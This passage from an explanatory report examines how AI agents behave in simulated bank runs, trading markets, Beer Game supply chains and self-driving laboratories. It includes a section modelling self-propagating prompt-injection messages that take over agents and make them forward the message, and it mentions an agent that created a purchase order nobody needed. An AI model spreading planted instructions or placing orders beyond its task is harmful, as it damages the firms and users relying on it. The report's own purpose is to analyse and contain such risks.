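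In the first setting, 15 depositors share a bank for up to 12 rounds. A depositor who withdraws gets back 1.00 for each unit deposited, and one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank holds little cash. Once that is gone, it must sell long-term assets for 0.85 per unit that would have paid 1.131 if held. To pay out one unit, it gives up assets that would have paid 1.33, but the withdrawal cancels a debt of only 1.114. If everyone stays, the bank pays them all in full with interest. On these figures, it can lose a little over half of its deposits before it becomes unable to pay the remaining depositors in full.

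The agents acted as depositors and could not talk to one another. Each saw the bank's accounts from the previous round and gave its probability of withdrawing. Withdrawing protects a depositor who expects others to leave, but it also weakens the bank, which gives the remaining depositors more reason to leave. The bank failed in 77% of runs, although no agent had instructions to cause trouble.

The second setting has eight lenders whose loans to one borrower fall due in batches. Each lender can demand repayment or extend its loan, and the borrower's assets pay out only later. The borrower defaulted in 83% of runs, nearly always before any of its assets had paid out. The third setting is a crowdfunding campaign that needs 14 of 15 possible pledges. It failed in only 23% of runs, probably because backers get their money back if the project never launches, so waiting to pledge does no immediate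 damage to anyone else.

A model that did well in one setting did not necessarily do well in another. DeepSeek agents acting as depositors kept the bank from failing in all five runs, but as lenders they caused the borrower to fail in all five.

Fu and colleagues then let agents make commitments that the simulation enforced. In one version, the bank, borrower or project founder paid agents to commit. In another, that same party asked them to sign an unpaid agreement that they could leave after giving notice. In the last, the participants organized a coalition themselves. The table gives the share of runs that ended well.

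| Setting | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Loans falling due | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Crowdfunding | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

Payments worked less well than one might expect in the first two settings, because promised payments add to what the bank or borrower owes. The timing of commitments seems to have mattered more. When agents had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. One depositor that had committed nothing cited the total committed by others as a reason to stay. But the commitment versions also gave agents more recent information than the basic version did, which may explain some of the improvement. With OpenAI's two models, banks still survived only one run in ten when a coalition was available.

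Fu and colleagues chose the numbers so that each setting would sit near the point of failure, so these failure rates are not forecasts. The depositors' prompt also reminded them that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". Even with higher returns and more cash, however, the bank survived only 3 of 20 runs. The experiment had no human comparison group, and people also run on banks, as when Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked for more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023. The experiment therefore can't show that language models are worse than people, only that competent models do not avoid bank runs on their own.

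### Trading systems without limits outside the model

At Knight Capital and Citigroup, the size of the loss depended largely on whether software that played no part in the trading decision could block an order. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) looked for such controls in 15 academic designs for AI trading systems, seven of which had released their code. None of the seven had code outside the language model that enforced a loss limit or a cap on holdings. The paper on one system, QuantAgent, describes an agent that monitors risk and a rule for cutting losses, but the released code contains neither.

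These are research prototypes, and none of the released programs can send an order to a broker. Someone who connects one to a real account could add limits, and the broker's pre-trade limits would still apply. But people build on these designs, and a safeguard that relies on the model may act too late, because TradingAgents, the most popular of them, took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

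To test what could happen without the missing limits, Wang and Saxena showed three current models an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, nearly always their entire holding. The researchers then simulated a thinly traded share in which each agent managed 300 shares for one individual investor and acted according to the decisions measured in the first test. With 400 agents, the fake headline lowered the price by almost 10% in every run. An ordinary selling program that sold the same 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered it by 2.6%. The agents caused a larger drop because they all sold within about four minutes, faster than other traders could buy.

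The human investors in the simulation had handed the decision to software, and they ended up with 5.2% less than if they had held their shares. They lost money because other people's agents made the same decision at the same time.

The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large shares never triggered in the main runs with 200 or 400 agents, because its price bands moved down with the market. Two automatic stops inside the trading system together held the fall to 1.1%. One froze new orders after an unusually sharp fall, and the other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. The second rule works only because it stops the agent without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss that sold at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits.

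Mixing the three models did not prevent the crash, which fits Ross and colleagues' finding about suppliers. Varying the agents' timing helped more. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%.

### When a malicious message dies out

Agents can also harm one another directly. Some attackers write messages that take over an agent and make it forward the same message, much as a computer worm spreads. Wang and Saxena describe this with a *branching model*, which follows the message from each affected agent to the next. If k agents read each message and each reader has a probability p of being taken over and passing it on, one affected agent affects an average of R = k × p others.

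If R, the average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect, is below one, the message dies out. The expected total number of affected agents, counting the first, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). In a security test, 10.7% of planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant of three models. At that rate, if five agents read each message, R is about 0.54 and a message would affect about two agents in total. If 20 agents read each message, R is about 2.1. The message may still die out by chance in the first few steps, but in this model it has an 85% chance of spreading indefinitely.

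The 10.7% figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it counts every agent that obeyed the planted instruction, including any that would not have passed it on. Only the product of the number of readers and the chance of success matters, so halving either has the same effect. A firm can limit who reads a message more reliably than it can make a model impossible to fool.

The mutual fund's selling program in 2010 had a similar threshold, but the effect spread through trading volume and prices, without anyone taking over any of the programs. The branching model does not cover that kind of spread. Making an agent harder to fool does not stop it from selling when the price has really fallen.

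### What central banks and regulators say

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the board's scientific committee, lists 11 existing features of AI that could add to such threats. It ranks each feature by how many kinds of risk it touches, not by how serious it is. Difficulty in monitoring AI comes first, followed by dependence on a few providers and the use of similar models. According to the report, similarity is not a new problem, since risk managers already learn the same theory and buy the same software.

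The report also criticizes something close to the proximity view, saying that company policies and the EU AI Act "understandably focus on protecting individuals" and so may not go far enough on risks to the whole system. Its proposals include stronger trading pauses and changes to how much capital and cash banks must hold.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. They prove that when many agents share one model, part of the risk remains however many agents there are, as in the table of correlated traders. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this part and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. The proof assumes, among other things, that no review can intercept an irreversible action, and the paper's numbers are only illustrations. Limiting dependence on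 one model may also help less if capable models from different companies behave alike anyway.

In June 2026 the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison and might need new rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. Soon afterwards the Bank was considering "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). In Wang and Saxena's simulation the fall came about four minutes after the headline, so a switch that a person had to trigger would probably have been too late.

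In November, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had also warned that the agents could threaten *liquidity*, meaning traders' readiness to buy when others want to sell. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee itself warned in its November assessment that autonomous AI could amplify price swings and liquidity pressures as its use in payments, trading and investment grows.

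### From simulated markets to real ones

The simulations are good at isolating a mechanism, such as identical reactions to one headline, but they can't show how often it will operate in a real market or how large the effect will be. Ross and colleagues' market had one share, and its value did not depend on anything the traders did. Real investors can move their money elsewhere, and a fall in one share can force sales of another. Professional traders might also spot a fake headline and buy the shares that agents sold in response. Wang and Saxena included such traders. When these traders bought twice as many shares, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did.

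Many real firms would also change their prompts or add a limit after one crash, whereas the simulated agents kept making decisions in the same way. But real markets could be riskier in another respect, because firms borrow to trade and lenders can force them to sell when prices fall. None of these simulated share markets included such borrowing or forced sales.

How much this matters today depends on how much trading language models do. Cecchetti and colleagues found in late 2025 that asset managers used AI mainly to support decisions that people made. The few funds that advertised their use of AI had done no better or worse than others. Use by individuals has grown since then. Wang and Saxena cite the US broker Robinhood, which reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026. That figure does not show how much the accounts trade or whether they hold the same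 shares. In a simulated market five times as deep as the original, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash. That is about 1% of Robinhood's total, but all 1,500 held the same share and followed the same model's decisions.

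## Supply chains run by AI agents in the Beer Game

The simulated traders affected one another through a shared price. Firms in a supply chain affect one another more directly, because one firm's order is the next firm's demand. If the umbrella retailer's model orders too much, the wholesaler's software cannot distinguish that mistake from a real increase in demand during a rainy month. Business schools have taught this problem for nearly 70 years with a simulation called the Beer Game, and researchers have now assigned all its roles to AI agents.

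### How the game works

The game has four players in a line: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships what it can to the firm or customers it serves, then decides how many cases of beer to order from its supplier. The factory orders from its production line. Shipments take two weeks to arrive, and orders also take time to reach the supplier. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but cannot deliver costs 1.00. The players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

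In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Although demand changes only once, human players usually run into severe shortages and then large surpluses. This is the *bullwhip effect*, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from shop to wholesaler to factory. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues write in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* that Jay Forrester developed the game in the 1950s to explain swings in production at General Electric.

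A simple ordering rule is enough to produce the effect. Suppose each firm wants its stock, plus whatever it has on order, to equal twice the latest order it received. When customers' purchases jump from four cases to eight, the retailer has to replace the eight it sold and raise its target from 8 to 16, so it orders 16. The wholesaler has to replace those 16 and raise its target from 8 to 32, so it orders 40. By the same rule, the distributor orders 112 and the factory starts making 328. A week later customers buy eight again, the retailer orders eight, and the other three order nothing. (The example leaves out the time that orders take to travel.)

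Each firm in this example mistook a one-time restocking order for a lasting rise in demand. Longer delays make the swings worse because each firm has to cover more weeks of demand. People also tend to overlook beer they have ordered but not yet received, so they order it again. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarizes a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue in which showing players one another's stock reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it.

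### AI agents against student teams

Long and colleagues gave each role to a separate AI agent, with all four agents running on the same language model. Each week an agent saw its own stock, backlog, latest incoming order and recent delivery, and had to reply with a quantity in a format that a program could read. Among the models tested, Microsoft's Phi-4 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 used the wrong format more than a quarter of the time.

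The researchers compared the AI agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams. In their first results, from 2025, the best AI set-up had costs 67% lower than the student teams' costs. In their 2026 experiments, the reduction reached 80% with a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its agents' costs averaged 652 over 20 weeks, against 3,207 for the students. These agents had a spending cap and information about current customer demand. Without either aid, their costs were still only 728.

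The student average is easy to beat because four of the 11 teams it includes did very badly. The median team's cost was 1,735, and the best agents' saving compared with that team would be about 62%. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini beat the student average with a cost of 2,142 but did worse than the median team. The researchers treated a twelfth team, whose costs reached 208,920, as an anomaly and left it out. The better agents' main advantage over people may be that they rarely lose control of the chain completely.

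Older models did much worse than the students. Costs with GPT-4o mini were more than twice the student average, and with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B they were more than three times that average. Long and colleagues noticed that newer models often applied a standard rule, ordering enough to bring stock back up to a target, while older models' orders often came with no coherent reason.

### Identical runs with different results

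To test reliability, the researchers ran a 25-week game 30 times with each of three models. Customer demand, prompts and rules were the same every time, but the agents' orders differed because language models' output is partly random. The table shows the costs when the agents had no aids.

| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation, as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
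| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Student teams' costs varied even more in the 25-week game, from 1,583 to 14,755 among the six teams that the researchers counted. But each team was made up of different people, and a company can find out which of its buyers are unreliable. A company that tested GPT-5 mini once and got a good result could still get a later run that cost more than twice the average.

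Small changes in wording also affected costs. In the 20-week game, the researchers replaced the instruction to minimize total costs with one to minimize a weighted average of backlog and storage costs, which means nearly the same thing in this game. The change cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but raised GPT-5 mini's by 22% and the Qwen model's by 70%.

### Agent bullwhip

The researchers compare an AI agent's orders for the same firm in the same week across repeated identical games. They call it *agent bullwhip* when the differences between these orders grow over time and up the supply chain. The ordinary bullwhip effect instead concerns how much a firm's orders change from week to week within one game.

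The researchers measure it with a ratio of variances. Number the firms from the customer's end, so that the retailer is 1 and the factory is 4. For firm k in week t, the ratio is

Ψ<sub>k</sub>(t) = (variance across runs of firm k's order in week t) / (variance across runs of firm k − 1's order in week t)

If Ψ is above one, the differences between runs grow at that step. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation for one week in four identical runs.

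| Firm | Orders in the four runs | Variance | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 0.5 | – |
| Wholesaler | 6, 8, 8, 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Distributor | 2, 8, 8, 14 | 18 | 9 |
| Factory | 0, 4, 10, 18 | 46 | 2.56 |

Multiplying the three ratios shows that the factory's variance is 92 times the retailer's. Every firm still orders eight cases on average, so a manager who looked only at averages would see no problem.

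The differences also grow over time at a single firm. If an agent orders too much in week 5, it has too much stock in week 8, and its later orders depend on that stock. The researchers also ran games in which customers bought exactly four cases every week. The differences still grew, both up the chain and over time, which confirmed that changes in demand were not the cause.

A simplified mathematical model explains why. Suppose each firm's target stock contains an independent random error with variance σ² every week. A firm that orders too much one week orders less the next to compensate, so each error disturbs two orders. The variance of firm k's orders across runs, once the chain has settled, is then at least

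2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ<sup>k−1</sup>)

Here Γ is a growth factor, which depends on each firm's ordering rule:

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

In this formula, θ is the number of weeks of demand the firm wants to cover, and λ is the weight it gives to the latest order when it forecasts demand. If θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The retailer's variance is then 2σ², and the factory's is at least 56σ².

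Companies traditionally reduce the bullwhip effect by smoothing their forecasts, which means lowering λ. This brings Γ closer to one, so each firm amplifies incoming swings less. But every firm still adds its own errors, and even with Γ almost at one, the factory's variance would be about four times the retailer's. Because the model makes the simplifying assumption that orders can be negative, it is less reliable for predicting the size of the effect than for explaining its pattern.

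### Why taking a vote did not help

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 answers for each order and then with 100. Costly extreme orders remained, and the runs differed from one another about as much as before. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

The researchers concluded that the models had no stable rule for managing stock. The agents overreacted to backlogs and neglected beer that was already on its way. Voting among 100 answers from one model fails here because all 100 can repeat the same mistake. Adding correlated traders did little to steady a market for much the same reason.

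This explanation seems incomplete. A perfectly consistent mistake would produce the same wrong order in every run, so some randomness must remain after the vote. If about half of a model's answers are 8 cases and half are 20, even a vote among 100 answers can produce either order. The supply chain then enlarges the difference. In the mathematical model, voting helps enough only if it removes nearly all the randomness from each decision.

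### Spending caps and extra training

The easiest remedy was a spending cap. Each agent had a fixed budget and could not place an order that exceeded it, however large its backlog. Long and colleagues found that the cap lowered total costs by a quarter for GPT-5 mini and by about 40% for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

In the 25-week game, the researchers capped spending at twice total customer demand. For Qwen-3 4B, this lowered the average cost by 22% and the worst run's cost by 45%, so the worst run with a cap cost about as much as an average run without one. Variation in cost between runs fell from 26% to 12% of the average. A cap on total spending can also catch a series of moderately excessive orders that a limit on each order would miss.

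The researchers could choose a sensible cap because they knew that customers would buy 184 cases during the game. A real wholesaler has to guess. A cap that is too high will let many bad orders through, and one that is too low will prevent its agent from responding when demand really rises.

Further training worked even better. Qwen-3 4B played groups of simulated games with randomly varying demand. After each group, training made an order more likely if it had led to lower costs than the same firm's orders in that week of the other games. In the standard game, the average cost then fell from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353, while the variation between runs halved to 13%. Every weekly order was below 100 cases. Adding a spending cap to the trained model helped only slightly more.

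However, this training combined the experience of all four firms in one shared model. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The firms in a real supply chain often have different owners, who might not want to pool their cost data. If they did pool it, they would all depend on the same model, and a flaw in that model could affect every firm at once. A firm can cap its own agent's spending without this cooperation.

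### Stronger agents in a weaker chain

Firms in a supply chain will probably buy different models. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) built chains that mixed a weaker and a stronger model from the same family, either DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4.1 with GPT-5. Customers bought a random number of cases each week, from zero to eight. They ran each combination 32 times for 20 simulated weeks, and all of them produced a bullwhip effect.

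Upgrading all four agents lowered the chain's total cost from 751 to 487 with DeepSeek and from 642 to 567 with GPT. Upgrading only the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory lowered that agent's own costs, but orders became less steady and the whole chain's costs rose above those of a chain with four weaker agents. Upgrading only the retailer helped moderately.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to what each agent could see. An agent further up the chain receives orders that other agents have already distorted, and a more capable model can respond more strongly to the distortion. Like people, all the agents also gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. The result is a problem for the proximity view, which relies on firms testing what they buy. A distributor that judged a new ordering agent by the distributor's own costs would consider the upgrade a success,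 even though its trading partners' costs rose.

The same study tested a conventional ordering rule without a language model. The rule averaged recent demand over several weeks and limited the size of each order, and it produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. Jiang and colleagues count this against the rule because they wanted to imitate human behavior, but it gives a company that only wants steady orders a reason to consider ordinary software first.

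### When sharing information helps

Orders became steadier in every chain when Jiang and colleagues let all the agents see one another's stock and backlogs. The average variance of orders fell from 31.4 to 13.7 with GPT-5 and from 58.5 to 40.4 with GPT-4.1. Some of the improvement may have come from a difference in the prompts, because agents with shared information were also told to "make globally optimal decisions", whereas the others had to decide based solely on their local situation.

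Long and colleagues reached a different conclusion about sharing stock levels, which helped little in their games and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Sharing current customer demand was more useful and cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. When the agents also received five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied, the stronger models did worse than with current demand alone. The two groups used different models, prompts and demand patterns, any of which might explain the disagreement. A company would have to test how its own agents respond to extra data.

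Companies are often reluctant to share all their information because they worry about leaks. In a second study, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026, *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*) let only two neighboring firms share information, and the benefits were comparable to those of full sharing. When they gave a stronger model to two firms that shared information in a chain of small Llama models, the whole chain became about as steady as one that ran entirely on a larger Qwen model.

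This does not necessarily contradict the harm from upgrading a single agent, because the two upgraded agents had access to information beyond their own stock. The study is a short conference abstract with few figures for the size of these effects, so its comparisons are rough.

### Companies that let software place orders

Some companies already let software do most of their ordering. PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, a US delivery company, has automated 90% of the purchasing for its DashMart convenience stores. Software from Atomic, a Boston startup, places daily purchase orders for hundreds of stores, and employees handle the exceptions it flags. Atomic says Good Chop, a HelloFresh brand, also uses its software to place purchase orders.

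These systems may have little in common with the agents in the Beer Game. Atomic's software sends routine orders according to rules the customer sets, and the company promises that every number can be traced to a rule and a model. That sounds more like conventional planning software than a language model that chooses a new quantity each week. Walmart describes "agentic systems" that help anticipate demand and keep orders moving through its network, which is a vaguer claim than saying that they place orders without approval.

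Elsewhere, a person can still step in before an order goes out. According to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* (2026), GrubMarket's agent drafts orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each one. *Flowr* (2026), a research system for supermarket chains, also produces orders for human review. Fortune's *AI grocery startup Vori raises 22 million to help independent retailers compete* (2026) describes software that creates purchase orders and helps grocers decide what to reorder.

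There seems to be no documented case of AI agents causing a bullwhip effect, or even one ruinous order, at a real company. This is only mildly reassuring, because a firm can return or discount surplus stock without telling anyone. The experiments also put an agent at every level of the supply chain, whereas a real retailer's agent may still order from a supplier whose human staff can call to check an unusually large order. That check will disappear if suppliers also hand the decision to agents, including agents that negotiate with other companies' agents.

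The closest example comes from *Anchor* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, in which GPT-5.5 found that there was enough stock and then created a purchase order anyway. The benchmark's automatic checks rejected the order for several reasons, including its price, quantity and delivery schedule. A supplier's software that checked only for a valid product code and a whole number might have accepted it.

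DashMart is at the retail end of its supply chain, the position where agents in the Beer Game ordered most steadily. In week 15, the retailer's orders hardly varied across the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B. Orders varied more at the wholesaler, and more still at the distributor and the factory. The retailer's agent probably ordered consistently because it saw the same customer demand in every run, while the other three agents saw only orders from other agents. Someone monitoring only the retailer's agent would have noticed almost nothing wrong.

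## The A-Lab and other automated laboratories

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Every agent in the Beer Game had accurate figures for its own stock, but this software has to work out from instrument readings what the robots have made. If it gets this wrong, it bases the next experiment on the mistake, perhaps before anyone has looked at the sample. This problem became public through a dispute over the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders.

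### From target to X-ray reading

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain of specialized machine-learning programs, none of which was an AI agent like the one at PocketOS.

The targets came from the Materials Project, an open database of known and predicted crystals. A program selected compounds that should be stable according to calculations but were not in the main database of crystals that people have made. It excluded compounds containing radioactive elements, mercury or arsenic, and any likely to react with air. From the rest, the researchers chose targets whose ingredients they could easily get.

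For each target, a model trained on 33,343 procedures from published papers proposed up to five recipes, based on those for similar compounds. Another model set the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray machine.

A crystal deflects X-rays at particular angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged. The machine produces a graph with a peak at each of these angles, and a mixture produces the peaks of all its ingredients. At the A-Lab, a neural network predicted which compounds were in the powder. Another program then adjusted a model of the mixture until its calculated graph matched the measured one as closely as possible, a technique called *Rietveld refinement*. If the target compound made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab recorded a success and stopped working on that compound.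 Otherwise it used its results to try another recipe.

The paper appeared in *Nature* on November 29, 2023. It reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

### Why critics found nothing new

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed out on X what he called "very serious problems". According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then offered to work with him on a full analysis. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products, including two more made after people reground and reheated the samples. They concluded that none of the 43 was a new material. In their view, the A-Lab had made only three of its targets as predicted, and other chemists had already reported all three.

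The most common error concerned the arrangement of atoms. Suppose a crystal has a set of similar positions, half of them holding magnesium and half nickel. The crystal is *ordered* if the two metals follow a fixed pattern and *disordered* if they fill the positions at random. Disorder is common in real materials but hard to calculate, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. A well-known disordered compound can therefore have an ordered version in the database that looks like a new material. When the A-Lab tried to make the ordered version, it could produce the known compound instead. The two can have almost identical X-ray graphs, so the software reported a success.

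Leeman and colleagues looked most closely at 36 products that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes. For 24 of them, they found no evidence of the predicted atomic order, and a disordered version was already known. Five of the 24 were probably compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s, all relatives of the pigment Naples yellow.

In 18 of the 36 cases, some of which also had the first problem, the calculated graph matched the measured one too poorly to prove much. It often lacked large peaks that the instrument had recorded. A single score for the overall match is part of the problem, because it gives no extra weight to the discrepancies that matter most. One small peak may be the only difference between the graphs of an ordered crystal and a disordered one, so an expert would check for that peak even though it hardly affects the score. For one compound of magnesium, vanadium,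 copper and oxygen, the decisive peak would have been at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10.

Leeman and colleagues did not have the raw measurements, so they reconstructed them from the published graphs, which they acknowledged lowered the quality of the data. Their critique is therefore better at showing that known compounds could explain the results than at proving what was in each sample. That was still enough to undermine the claim, because anyone who claims a new material has to rule out the known ones.

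### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. He accepted that a person could analyze the samples better, but wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". That fairly describes an engineering demonstration, but it does not answer the objection that readers of *Nature* had learned of 41 new materials.

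The journal published a correction on January 19, 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Author Correction* that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". According to the corrected paper, many of the targets, or compounds very similar to them, appear in earlier experimental reports.

The correction also removed one compound that was in the software's training data by mistake, which lowered both the number of targets and the number of successes by one. The team then reanalyzed the other 40 successes by hand. It confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, because known compounds could also account for their X-ray graphs. Independent reviewers checked this reanalysis.

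| | Original paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | – | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

The 36 in this table are not the same set as the 36 products that Leeman and colleagues examined most closely. Their set included the two that needed human help and left out seven in which the target made up less than half of the sample.

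The correction settles only part of the dispute. The corrected paper counts an attempt as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties, and because chemists usually already knew of the disordered version. The critics seem to have been right about novelty, the claim that attracted attention. The work still supports the more modest but useful conclusion that a laboratory running mostly unattended can often make something close to its target.

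An outside chemist noticed the problem within weeks of publication, but the formal correction took almost 26 months. The one-line summary on the corrected paper's page in a public archive still gives the old figure of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, and at least two reviews of the field, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* and *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, repeat it.

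### Where a false success goes next

The A-Lab acts on its own readings, so a wrong reading can affect later experiments. Most directly, if it records a failed attempt as a success, it stops searching for a recipe that works.

Misidentifying a substance could also introduce errors into the A-Lab's record of which pairs of substances react and what they form, which every later experiment draws on. The A-Lab identified 88 such reactions in these experiments. If a new recipe begins by forming the same substances as one that failed, the A-Lab doesn't test it further, which can cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%. But if the software has misidentified one of those substances, the A-Lab could reject a good recipe without completing the test. Like Cloudflare's bot scores of zero, this failure would be silent, because there would be no strange result for anyone to question. This risk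 is inferred from the A-Lab's design, as the critique dealt with its final products and not this record.

Errors can also reach other research groups. In *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, Dairaghi explains that once people have made a crystal, it goes back into shared databases, which help train the programs that predict the next ones. The A-Lab's own recipe models were trained on published papers. A mislabeled compound could therefore mislead several laboratories, none of which has the original sample to check. Dairaghi also reports that the A-Lab's team has since published a method that flags unclear X-ray results for a human expert. This should help with doubtful readings, but it can't catch errors that the software makes with high confidence.

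In at least one reported case, an automated laboratory continued from a result it had wrongly treated as a success. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for controls in self-driving laboratories, describes an AI-directed synthesis that made the intended product and an unexpected by-product. The two had the same mass, so the instrument that identified molecules by mass could not distinguish them. The system went on to the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a different kind of measurement. The error mainly spoiled an experiment, but with other chemicals an unidentified by-product could be dangerous.

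### Accidents and safety tests

There is much less evidence about physical accidents. *Safe-SDL* lists reactions that overheated under AI-recommended conditions, collisions between robots and other objects, incompatible mixtures caused by misidentified materials, and biology experiments in which departures from the protocol weakened containment. It names no laboratory, date or injury for any of these, so it does not show how often they happen or how long they take to stop. Szymanski and colleagues report that about 3.9% of operations at the A-Lab's stations had exceptions over a year and a half. Staff could deal with these by hand, and the figure is not a count of accidents.

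Researchers have instead tested what language models know about laboratory safety. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, getting 86.6% right. On a sample of 100 questions, 50 students and postdocs with safety training averaged 65.5% without looking anything up.

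The scenarios were harder. In one test, a model had to list the hazards in a situation, such as students heating flammable solvents in open containers. Its score was the share of hazards on the experts' list that its answer covered. No model reached 70%. The models were better at naming common hazards (70% on average) than at spotting improper operation (53%). That gap is worrying in software meant to supervise a procedure.

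GPT-4o mini scored highest partly because it gave longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues required every model to name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o beat it. Omitting a hazard is also different from giving dangerous advice, and no people took the scenario tests for comparison. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models would do. The gap between the two formats is probably more useful than the scores themselves, because hazards in a laboratory are seldom presented as multiple-choice questions.

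### Limits outside the model

*Safe-SDL* argues for putting fixed limits around the equipment, so that safety does not depend on the AI getting its plan right. The limits are similar to the pre-trade limits a broker places on a trading program. Someone first defines the conditions in which the laboratory may operate, including maximum temperatures and pressures, chemicals that must not come into contact, and areas that robots must not enter.

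A filter then checks each command as the equipment runs. It uses a quantity h that measures the remaining safety margin, and in the simplest version it requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a constant that the designer chooses. Suppose a reactor must stay at or below 100°C, so that h is 100 minus its temperature, and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 80°C, the temperature may rise by at most 2°C a minute. At 95°C the limit is half a degree a minute, and at 100°C the temperature may not rise at all. If the AI commands faster heating, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies the rule, and otherwise it passes the command through unchanged.

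For whole operations, *Safe-SDL* adds a sequence like the one a bank's database uses for a payment. The system reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulation against the limits, carries out the operation and confirms the result. In one example, an AI planned to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicted a dangerous temperature spike, so the system rejected the plan, and the AI revised it to add the catalyst over 30 minutes.

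The argument rests on existing systems and other researchers' benchmarks, not a new controlled trial. The filter also needs accurate information about what is happening in the reactor. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that novel reactions are harder to simulate and may need wider safety margins, which is a drawback because self-driving laboratories exist largely to try new things. A temperature limit would not have caught the A-Lab's errors, since a furnace can stay within its limits while the software misidentifies the powder inside.

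### A monitor that needed a list of safe places

In *Chemist Eye*, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the University of Liverpool tried using AI as a safety monitor. Their system combines ordinary and heat-sensing cameras with models that can interpret images. It looks for people without lab coats, people who may have collapsed, and overheating equipment. It can warn staff and move mobile robots, whose lithium batteries could make a fire worse.

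The team tested it on recordings from a real laboratory with three mobile robots, and simulated the emergencies because staging a fire would have been unsafe. They reported scores of 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for deciding where the robots should go.

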